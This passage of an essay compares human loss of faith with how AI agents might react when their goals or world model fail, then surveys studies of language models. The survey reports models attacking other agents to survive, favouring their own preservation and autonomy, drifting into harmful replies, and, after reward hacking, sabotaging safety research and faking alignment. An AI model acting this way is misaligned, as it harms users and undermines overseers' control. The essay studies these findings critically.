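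The monastics denied the self most firmly, but they were the most afraid of losing it and the least willing to give up the medicine. When thirty Buddhist scholars answered as a good Buddhist should, their fear score was only 2.23. The abstract's claim that monastics feared death more than any other group is slightly overstated, because their total scores, which also covered worries about family and punishment after death, were similar to those of most other groups.

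Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics had not absorbed the doctrine deeply enough. Remembering a first kiss or imagining next summer gives people a strong sense of being the same person over time, whatever they believe. Buddhist tradition similarly distinguishes a philosophical belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an innate one, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants was a long-term meditator.

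This explains why the doctrine might fail to reduce fear, but not why the monastics were more afraid than everyone else. Nichols and colleagues suggest that Christians and Hindus expect a soul to survive death, while monastics feel they have a self in this life but don't expect it to continue into the next. This doesn't easily explain the results for nonreligious Americans. Many of them presumably also expect the self to end at death, yet as a group they feared losing it about as much as the Christians did.

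The monastics may have been more honest about wanting the medicine, but then all the other groups must have been less honest, and it isn't obvious which answer people would be ashamed of. The monastics may also have understood the questions differently. Their religion teaches that people fear death because they cling to a self, so a monk might be stating doctrine when he agrees that death is frightening "because of" the loss of the self. The scholars' low score counts against this, since they knew the doctrine at least as well. Training that encourages monastics to think about death could also make them more afraid of it, and the study could not detect this because it questioned people only once.

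The results do not show a survival drive unaffected by doctrine, because the monastics would then have been about as afraid as everyone else. The lay Tibetans fit that pattern better, since they mostly rejected a lasting core self but feared its loss about as much as Americans did. The monastics' stronger wish to live does not show fallback either, because they still had an organizing value concept in Buddhism, which includes the denial of the self. Tibetan Buddhists regard a human life as a rare opportunity to work towards enlightenment, so a monk who keeps the medicine may want six more months to practise his religion.

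## Which human mechanisms an artificial agent might share

People who lose a worldview mostly go on wanting things. Former believers keep some of their religion's values, at least for a while, and volunteers in New Zealand who lost their religion usually went on volunteering. An artificial agent may not keep going in the same way when its goals no longer fit its model of the world. Dai's robot, which had one utility function and no other motives, crashed when this happened.

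### The transfer argument

An argument from people to an artificial agent needs three premises:

1. People who lose an organizing value concept tend to respond in a certain way.
2. A certain mechanism makes them respond in that way.
3. The artificial agent has that mechanism, or something that does the same job.

If all three are true, we have a reason to expect the agent to respond the same way after a similar loss. The third is easy to overlook. People and phones both work badly in the cold, but only people shiver, because shivering depends on muscles.

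The argument also requires all three premises to be true. Someone might give the first premise a probability of 0.8, the second 0.5 if the first is true, and the third 0.4 if the first two are true. The probability that all three are true would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. In that case, the argument would give little reason to expect the agent to respond as people do, though it could still do so for some other reason.

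The human studies support the first premise best for persistence. They support it much less for fallback, since the Chinese Protestants who left their faith showed no particular increase in how much they valued pleasure or security. A good candidate mechanism should therefore explain why old aims so often survive and why basic drives don't usually take over.

### Innate drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and learns almost everything during a person's life. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives that evolution built in. It sends the larger system reward signals, for example when a hungry person eats. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire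 for justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives.

The smaller system has no direct access to learned concepts. A circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects dark shapes expanding overhead and makes the mouse run, whether or not it has learned anything about hawks. Hunger and pain likewise don't depend on a belief in God, so they should persist after someone loses that belief.

Byrnes also lists innate drives that produce sympathy, guilt and loyalty. If he is right, Anna's pity for the hungry comes from an innate drive, as her own appetite does, and losing God gives her no reason to feel less of it. His account therefore predicts that much of her motivation will persist, and it doesn't predict that selfish drives will take over.

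A theory that traces every desire to innate drives can explain almost anything. If Anna keeps volunteering, we can attribute it to sympathy, and if she takes up gambling, to some other drive. To test the second premise, researchers would need to say beforehand which drives supported which of her activities. Depression also shows that innate drives can weaken along with a person's other motives, so they are not guaranteed to remain when those motives are lost.

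The third premise is weaker still, because artificial agents have no hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks that an agent with general intelligence would probably need a curiosity drive early in its training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people or language. He doesn't think it would need hunger, pain or social instincts. He points out that some sociopaths plan and reason very well, and can explain what honour requires without being moved by it. Developers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. An agent with that drive might keep it through a change of worldview, but we would learn little about people from its behaviour.

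In a machine, the closest equivalent to an innate drive is a reward signal that separate code computes without using the agent's concepts. But developers often switch this signal off when training ends, so an agent in use may receive no reward at all, whereas a person's hypothalamus keeps signalling hunger throughout life.

### Motives that outlive their reasons

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, rejected the idea that adult motives still draw their energy from a few basic instincts. He gave the example of a man who went to sea to earn a living and came to love it. The man is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport called a motive functionally autonomous when it grows out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it.

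Some of his evidence came from experiments. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Others kept taking a long path to their goal for a time after learning a short one. Factory workers who sped up for a bonus kept up the faster pace after the bonus ended. Functional autonomy would explain persistence directly. Anna may have started at the food bank because God wanted it, but after ten years she cares about the place for its own sake.

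The psychologist William McDougall had objected that if habits could become motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet hardly anyone gets dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted this and revised his idea, arguing that a skill motivates people only while it is imperfect. A child learning to walk will walk for its own sake, and a craftsman stays motivated all his life because his work is never perfect. By this account, Anna's wish to run the food bank better should survive her loss of faith more easily than the prayer she has recited every night since she was six.

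The evidence on former believers doesn't fit functional autonomy perfectly. Their religious residue seems to fade over the years, whereas Allport's miser grows more miserly long after he has stopped being poor. Perhaps some old values never became independent of religion and take time to fade.

Something like functional autonomy occurs in every trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, and unless someone changes them again, the network keeps doing what earned it reward after the reward has stopped. But this persistence alone may not be enough to count as a motive. The retired sailor can pursue his love of the sea in new ways, such as buying a boat. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to take parcels to bay 4 to be loaded onto a lorry, and someone bricks up the bay. The robot has something like an autonomous motive if it finds another way to get the parcels onto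 the lorry, but only an uncorrected habit if it keeps driving into the wall.

An agent that calculates everything from an explicit utility function should have no functional autonomy. It takes parcels to the bay only because this serves its final goal, and stops as soon as that is no longer true. Nick Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new. This flexibility is usually an advantage, but it means none of the agent's subgoals would remain if it lost its final goal.

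### Many separately learned values

Shard theory, proposed by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, offers a different reason why people don't crash. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, explains that the theory treats values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, when a woman's joke makes her friend smile, her brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, she has a friendship shard that influences her whenever she could see her friends.

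When several shards are active, each makes the agent more likely to choose certain plans. Some invented numbers can illustrate what might happen when Anna loses the shard concerned with God.

| Choice | Bids in favour | Bids against | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food bank | God 4, pity 3, company 2 | Sleep 3 | 9 to 3, she goes | 5 to 3, she goes |
| Pray at bedtime | God 4, calm 1 | Sleep 2 | 5 to 2, she prays | 1 to 2, she stops |

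God had the same weight in both decisions, but only the food bank had enough other support to continue. No fallback drive is needed to explain why some activities persist and others end, since the bid for sleep stays the same throughout.

The example assumes that pity and company don't depend on God. If Anna pities strangers only because she sees them as God's children, her bid for pity will disappear along with her faith. That leaves the bids 2 to 3 against getting up on Saturday, so she will stay in bed. Tolstoy lost interest in his estate, his writing and his family together, which would be a strange coincidence if he valued each independently. Depression could explain it, but then having many values would do little to protect someone from depression.

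The theory's scope is also unclear. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shard theory* thought it was correct for very basic reinforcement learning systems but suspected that larger systems might develop higher-level goals as they become more complex. Nobody has counted a person's shards or measured their bids, so the theory rarely makes predictions as definite as those in the table.

An artificial agent could meet the third premise fairly easily if its training rewarded it for many different things in many different settings. An agent trained only to win at chess probably couldn't meet it. More capable agents may lose this protection. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. An agent that merged its separate values into one consistent function might plan better.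 But if it defined that function in terms of its current world model, a single change to the model could disrupt all its goals at once.

### Support from other people

The last candidate mechanism is support from a community, which lies mostly outside the person. The members of Jensen's sect kept their choir and potluck dinners when they no longer took his predicted dates seriously. The rise in deaths of despair after the repeal of Sunday trading laws also suggests that a congregation can protect people, although it doesn't show which part of churchgoing protects them.

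The psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, proposes one way other people might preserve a person's values. When a society's structure changes, people learn to value whatever now goes along with rewards. They also copy what others do, which preserves older values and keeps the change from being too sudden. If Anna's friends still arrive at the food bank at nine every Saturday, she has an example to follow even while she can't say why going matters. This framework is theoretical and doesn't show how much of former believers' persistence comes from copying.

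Artificial agents can also have this kind of support. Operators can notice that an agent has stopped working and give it a new instruction, and an agent that learns from examples can copy others. But company helps people largely because they want it. A widow goes back to her bridge club because she misses her friends or doesn't want to let them down. An agent with no such motive has no reason to listen to its operators once its goals have failed, unless they retrain it. If they did, they would be repairing a machine, and the third premise would be false.

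Copying is also less useful when everyone has the same problem. People in a parish attend for different reasons and doubt at different times, if at all. But a company might run a thousand copies of one agent and update their world model on the same night, leaving none with working goals for the others to copy. The Millerites all saw their prophecy fail on the same day, and some still found an answer together, but they had different minds and a Bible to consult.

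### Three kinds of agent

Some agents have an explicit utility function that a programmer defined over the states of a fixed world model. Such an agent never changes its model itself, so it has an ontological crisis only when somebody installs a better one, as the prankster did to Dai's robot.

Other agents learn by reinforcement. According to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, such an agent's only goal is to maximise expected reward, so it may hijack its own reward signal. If this is right, it is also protected against ontological crises. De Blanc pointed out that an agent whose goals concern only its own inputs can replace its model of the world without losing those goals, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. A cleaning robot rewarded for a low reading on its dirt sensor can learn quantum mechanics and still pursue a low reading, but it can also get one by covering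 the sensor. De Blanc rejected this solution because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for that.

Shard theorists argue that a trained agent need not seek reward. They think a cleaning robot might come to value clean floors, or the sight of its brush turning, because these used to come before a reward. Another participant in the *Shard theory* discussion thought it was a mistake to apply this claim to people or to the alignment of advanced AI. The disagreement matters because a robot that values clean floors has a goal in the outside world, so it can have an ontological crisis about floors.

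A language model first learns to predict human writing. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. This fine-tuning is often a form of reinforcement learning, so this kind of agent overlaps with the previous one.

| Mechanism | Explicit utility function | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | Only if a programmer adds one that the new model can still express | The reward signal could do this job while it lasts | None from biology, though it can imitate people who have them |
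| Motives that outlive their reasons | No, since a means has no value without the goal | Trained behaviour continues, but may be mere habit | The same, and it may also imitate persistent people |
| Many separate values | Only if a programmer writes in several independent ones | Likely if its training was varied | Likely, because it learned from many writers and tasks |
| Support from others | Only if the function gives weight to what people say | Possible if people's approval earned reward | Likely to respond to instructions and examples |

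The language model could respond as people do without sharing any of the mechanisms. Its training text includes accounts of people who lost their faith, and it may respond to a similar situation as they did. Bostrom suggested that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the human's motives, so we could partly predict them. A language model is not such a copy, but it may inherit patterns of behaviour from human writing. In that case, the third premise would be false, but the conclusion might still be true.

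However, a model may inherit a distorted picture of people. Tolstoy wrote a famous book about his despair, but people who lose their faith and keep volunteering at a food bank seldom write memoirs. A model that learned mainly from dramatic accounts might imitate a crisis that most people never have.

### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc tried to calculate the translation that Dai's robot lacked, for an agent with an explicit utility function. In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

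The method searches for a translation t that gives, for each new square, the probability that it corresponds to each old one, and a reverse translation r from old squares to new. With a good pair, either model can be used in place of the other. For example, the agent can start on a new square, translate it into the old model, predict the result of a step to the right there, and translate that result back. This should match the new model's prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

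Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of predicted moves in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of predicted observations. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The method chooses t and r to make this total as small as possible, with the terms containing T added up over both actions:

D(T₁ ‖ r T₀ t) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ t) + D(T₀ ‖ t T₁ r) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ r)

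This version follows de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the two observation terms, presumably by mistake.

A computer program started from random values and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, it matched the two ends to each other almost perfectly and split the new middle square between two old ones. Each new square's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, which is to stand on the second square from the left.

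| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The second goal is harder because square 2 was both second from the left and third from the right in the old corridor, and these are different squares in the new one. The method favors the square that is second from the left, but if the programmer chose square 2 because it was beside a door three squares from the right end, the agent will now stand in the wrong place. The agent can't learn the programmer's reason from the structure of the two models.

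De Blanc called the method ad hoc and listed several limits. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The program also sometimes produced poorer translations, which is why he ran it ten times. Even the best translation loses information. An agent that translates the new middle square into the old model and back assigns only a 28 percent probability to the middle square.

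A deeper problem is that the method always finds an answer. For each new state, the probabilities of the old states must add up to 1, so the method cannot show that an old state has no counterpart. If Anna's goal were to please God, and her new model contained no God, the method would select the new states that behaved most like the old ones in which God was pleased. These might be states in which her priest was pleased. Anna would then have a goal to pursue, but she probably would not accept it as what she had wanted.

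### Rescuing a utility function

In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers what an agent should do when it learns that something it values is not what it thought. He asks readers to imagine that people value warmth in the world for its own sake, then discover that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They might despair, concluding that heat does not really exist, or they might decide that heat was particle motion all along and go on valuing it.

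Yudkowsky recommends the second response. His default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. He argues that physics shows only what heat consists of, and that someone who despairs has added the value judgement that only the basic ingredients of the universe can be valuable. We had no reason to expect the universe to be built out of the concepts we were born with, so it would be odd to make our values depend on whether it is.

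He admits that logic alone doesn't settle the matter. An agent that has erased every feeling about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values particle motion, so neither has a reason to become the other. His argument is for someone who is still confused and still has the old feelings. That person will probably agree that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

This argument works better for people than for some machines. Someone who has half accepted nihilism still has feelings about warmth and may, as the Arbital article puts it, "snap out of it". Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that people can't edit their own minds. An agent that could edit itself might delete its concern for warmth in a moment of confusion, and no argument would then bring it back. The argument would also have nothing to appeal to in an agent that never had any feelings about warmth apart from its utility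 function.

Yudkowsky treats the loss of God differently from the discovery about heat, because the believer's theory of goodness rested on a factual mistake. Someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted could despair, find the nearest thing to God and obey that, or give up the theory and return to the feelings that led to it. He finds the third option the most appealing. Anna would then ask what she cared about before she explained it in terms of God, and might decide that she cared about hungry people. De Blanc's method can only look for the nearest substitute, because it starts from the stated goal and searches for the closest match.

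Returning to earlier feelings has risks. The Arbital article points out that people may have come to believe in equal rights partly because they thought God had created everyone equal. If they discarded every moral view that came partly from a mistaken belief, they might lose some of their best ones. Yudkowsky leaves open which views to keep. He also imagines aliens born feeling that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right. If they learned that the queen was not all-knowing, they would have no earlier feelings to return to and could only adjust their idea of a valid command. An agent whose programmer hard-coded its goals would be in much the same position.

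### Why instrumental convergence is not a fallback drive

Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, prevent changes to their utility functions and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. At first sight, this suggests that an agent whose goals or worldview had failed might fall back on seeking survival and resources.

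But on this theory, an agent seeks to survive because survival helps it achieve something else. Suppose a coin-collecting robot expects to collect 100 coins if it keeps running and 10 if someone switches it off today. It has a reason to give up as many as 89 coins to stay on. If its utility function now gives every outcome a value of zero, staying on is worth no more than being switched off, so the robot has no reason to give up even one coin. If the function is undefined, the robot can't compare the two outcomes.

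Bostrom disliked the word "drive" partly because it suggests a psychological urge. He remarked that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so helps them with many of their other aims. Hunger is different, since people can feel hungry even when they have no plans that eating would serve. Bostrom also noted that people usually value survival for its own sake, so their desire to survive could outlast their other goals. An artificial agent need not value survival in that way.

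Some unusual goals give even a perfectly functioning agent no reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and two AIs that share a goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to make way for the stronger. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the general arguments for expecting these drives in AIs intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical.

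Instrumental convergence matters more before a crisis than after it. An agent with a working goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it. If the agent can foresee that a new world model will make its goal meaningless, it has a reason to translate the goal into the new model's terms beforehand, or to reject the new model.

The best defence of convergence is that an agent will rarely lose all its goals. A robot might be unable to tell whether a half-melted lump is a coin but still be sure about the coins in a jar, and those would give it a reason to stay switched on. At the end of his paper, De Blanc made the related suggestion that designers could specify utilities for only some states of a model and have the agent generalise to the rest.

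Uncertainty could have the same effect. Suppose the coin robot assigns a probability of 95 percent to the new model, in which everything has a utility of zero, and 5 percent to the old one. Staying on is then worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 coins more than switching off. The difference is small, but it determines what the robot does because the new model values all options equally. This requires a programmer to have chosen to count meaningless outcomes as zero. If they stay undefined, the total is undefined too, and the robot crashes despite its uncertainty.

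An agent might also expect to discover later what its goal should be. It could then have a reason to survive and gather resources, because these would help with almost any goal it might settle on. It has this reason only if it already cares about achieving whatever it eventually decides is worthwhile, which is itself a very general goal. Kahane suggested that people may have a similar general desire.

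From the outside, an agent that has lost its goal could look much like a person who has fallen back on survival, because it would spend most of its time protecting itself and acquiring resources. The difference should show once it has a definite goal again. If it wanted resources only as a means, it will start to use them up, and it will let someone switch it off if that serves the new goal better.

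## What language models do when their goals or self-image are disturbed

No experiment described here reproduces what happened to Anna or the Crow. To do that, researchers would need a language model whose values are organized around a concept, and they would have to convince it that the concept no longer applied, then observe its behavior for a long time. So far, they have tested smaller disturbances that are easier to control.

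| Disturbance | What researchers did | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing task | Told agents to do as they liked, or let two copies of a model talk | Someone with a free week and no plans |
| Threat to survival | Put agents in a simulated world where their energy could run out | Two people in a lifeboat without food |
| Change of character | Held conversations that drew a model away from its usual manner | An adviser who gets caught up in a client's troubles |
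| New claim about itself | Trained a model to say that it is conscious | Someone who adopts a new theory of what they are |
| Bad training signal | Trained a model on harmful answers, or rewarded it for cheating | An apprentice at a crooked firm |
| New belief about conduct | Trained a model on documents that call cheating acceptable | A convert who has learned the doctrine but kept old habits |

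### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six commercial models three times each without giving them a task. In each run, a program restarted the model with its earlier notes whenever it finished a response, for ten cycles. The model could only store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but never wrote first.

All 18 runs produced organised activity. In seven, including all six with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent read up on how ants find food, invented a search method based on "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and found four bugs by working through the code in its notes. Four agents ran experiments on themselves. One, a Gemini agent, predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. The other seven agents, including all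 three Claude Opus 4.1 agents, built philosophical theories about their own nature.

The agents had a task of sorts, so their behavior is less clearly the opposite of motivational loss than it looks. The prompt called each one an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Dai's robot had no such instruction. The program also restarted the models every time they finished, so they couldn't stop. Szeider had set the models to respond with little randomness, which makes the similarity between runs of the same model less striking.

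No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is evidence against the idea that a model without a task falls back on self-preservation, but only weak evidence, because nothing threatened the agents and they had few means of protecting themselves.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, described another kind of free time in its May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4. Its researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other about whatever they liked. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, one researcher recalled that basically all the conversations turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to mutual gratitude, and finally to something like spiritual bliss. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

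The last stage, bliss, does not seem to be a retreat into pleasure. Nautilus quotes Anthropic as saying that models free to end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the gratitude but before the bliss. If they had been seeking bliss, they would have had a reason to continue.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to an image generator repeatedly copying its own picture until it becomes a caricature. A slight bias in each step can add up. If every reply were 5 percent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about four times as effusive as the first. On this explanation, a slight tendency to answer warmth with more warmth is enough to produce the pattern, without any hidden wish for bliss.

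Anthropic later repeated the test on seven Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each, according to the digest *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 percent, and for Opus 4, at about 35 percent. For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity", presumably the question of whether the models were only putting on a performance, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. Differences in training are a likelier cause of this variation than a basic drive shared by all such models, which would be unlikely to change so much from one version to the next.

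### Agents that can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for a survival drive in agents placed on a simulated 30 by 30 grid. Agents used one unit of energy per step when standing still and two when moving, and died if they ran out. They could find food, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

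In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch a treasure to the north and warned them that poison on the way would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no game sentence) | Obeyed despite the poison |
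|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

One agent messaged its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami concluded that some models have genuine survival instincts. But five of the eight models never attacked in this test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one trial with it, a difference that chance could produce.

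The treasure test is also ambiguous. Every model except GPT-4o mini always obeyed when the path was safe, so the poison clearly deterred some of them. The three models that always obeyed, with or without poison, got 13 or 14 squares north when there was no poison and about 7 when there was, so they seem to have died on the way. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore also have had a reason to avoid the poison. Refusing to cross may show only that survival was useful for the task, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict.

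Masumori and Ikegami traced the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. The effect of the extra sentence fits imitation better than anything like hunger, because a starving person doesn't need less food after hearing that it is all a game. But imitation doesn't fully explain the result, since human players often kill each other in games.

The researchers tried replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases and found similar behaviour. A stronger test would keep the rules but remove the whole survival story. Each agent could have a "balance" instead of energy, and be removed from a list instead of dying when its balance reached zero. If GPT-4o still took its neighbour's balance, familiar stories about starvation would be a less likely explanation for the behaviour.

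### Drifting out of character

Fine-tuning teaches a language model to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, out of the many it can imitate. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a theory called the persona selection model, which holds that users are in effect talking to this character. If the theory is right, disturbing the character could change the model's behaviour in many areas at once.

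Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, play up to 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant, ranging from reviewers and consultants, which were close to it, to ghosts and bards, which were far from it. The researchers could then place any reply on this scale.

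Next, another AI system played the user in 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing. All three drifted from it most when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing them about AI self-awareness.

This drift can have serious effects. One simulated user believed they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience and said their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

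The drift doesn't much resemble a person's crisis, however, because it seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, and a few ordinary questions can partly reverse it. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it moved back towards the assistant, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

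Lu and colleagues also pushed the models away from the assistant character by altering their internal activity. Qwen often invented a human life for itself, with a birthplace and years of work experience. Llama and Gemma, when pushed far enough, wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Models that were further from the assistant gave more harmful answers on average, but the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the assistant. If losing the assistant character exposed one set of basic drives, the two roles should have produced similar answers.

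The models in this study were not the most capable available, and none used extended reasoning. Real users may also behave differently from simulated ones.

### Claiming to be conscious

Changing what a model says about itself comes closer to disturbing its self-image. According to gentic.news, researchers at Truthful AI and Anthropic fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim it is conscious. The model then favoured its own preservation and greater autonomy on tasks the training had not covered. Claude Opus 4 showed similar preferences without this training. The news report gives too little detail to tell how strong or consistent the new preferences were.

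The model's resistance to being switched off could have come from an inference, since something conscious may have more to lose. It could also have come from a character the model adopted, because conscious machines in science fiction often fight for their survival. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by training a second model to claim consciousness in the voice of a contented hermit who does not mind dying. If that model didn't resist being switched off, the character would matter more than the claim to be conscious.

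Models' claims about consciousness also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported having experiences when prompted to attend to their own processing. They almost always denied having any after comparison prompts, including some that raised the subject of consciousness. In a Llama model, the reports became more common when researchers weakened internal features linked to role play and deception. This is some evidence against the view that the reports are role play, but it doesn't show that they are true.

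### Bad training and new characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and one advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when they trained models on secure code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. Since flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment, the models seem to have learned something about the kind of speaker who would secretly give such code to a user.

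*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The model gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas, but it became broadly misaligned only after the researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice. If bad training merely exposed a general malice that safety training had been holding back, as the end of her church's prohibition exposed Anna's sexual desire, this model should have been malicious from the start. Safety training did offer some protection in a different experiment, which used reinforcement learning.

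Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then compared the models' internal activity before and after the bad training. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers found a feature that became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Some models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment, which suggests that the helpful character had not been destroyed.

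In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four other models. After training on subtly harmful advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 percent of test questions. Strengthening a single feature in one of them, without any harmful training, raised the rate to 62 percent. Three features in a Gemma model produced different characters. One demanded that the whole world worship it, another laid down rules about how men and women should behave, and the third wrote like someone rallying a crowd.

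Most of these characters sought power or control. Villains in stories usually do too, so this may not be the will to power that a follower of Frankl might see in it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on AI-written questions and answers based on this material reliably made them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on the human-written pages themselves did not. Models may have learned the characters from such stories, but more training on the stories is apparently not enough to make a model adopt one.

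A simple switch of character does not explain everything, either. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer 30 moral questions as each of 100 different people, ten times each. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating for 19 percent of its answers. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and to 48 percent after training on secure code. Models also gave less consistent answers when they played the same person again. Both kinds of fine-tuning therefore made it harder for models to play distinct people, and the harmful kind did so more. The models lost no detectable general knowledge, so the damage was fairly specific.

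This damage looks more like a breakdown than the model adopting a new character, but it doesn't reveal a basic drive. A survival drive would not explain why a model playing a moderate churchgoer starts answering every question with a 0 or a 5. The evidence on emergent misalignment favours learned characters over drives as the explanation. It also suggests that models lose some of their ability to keep those characters apart.

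Misalignment can also begin with reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developers intended, for example by making a program quit before anyone can test it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to do this on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share their developers' aims. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect on real coding tasks, with more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

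MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it no longer learned to do so elsewhere. As with the flawed code for teaching, the same act now had a different apparent meaning.

### A belief that changed what the model said

Prompts work only while someone includes them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether a model could instead learn beforehand that cheating is acceptable and carry that belief into later training. Of the experiments described here, theirs comes closest to changing what a model believes about right and wrong and then observing how it behaves.

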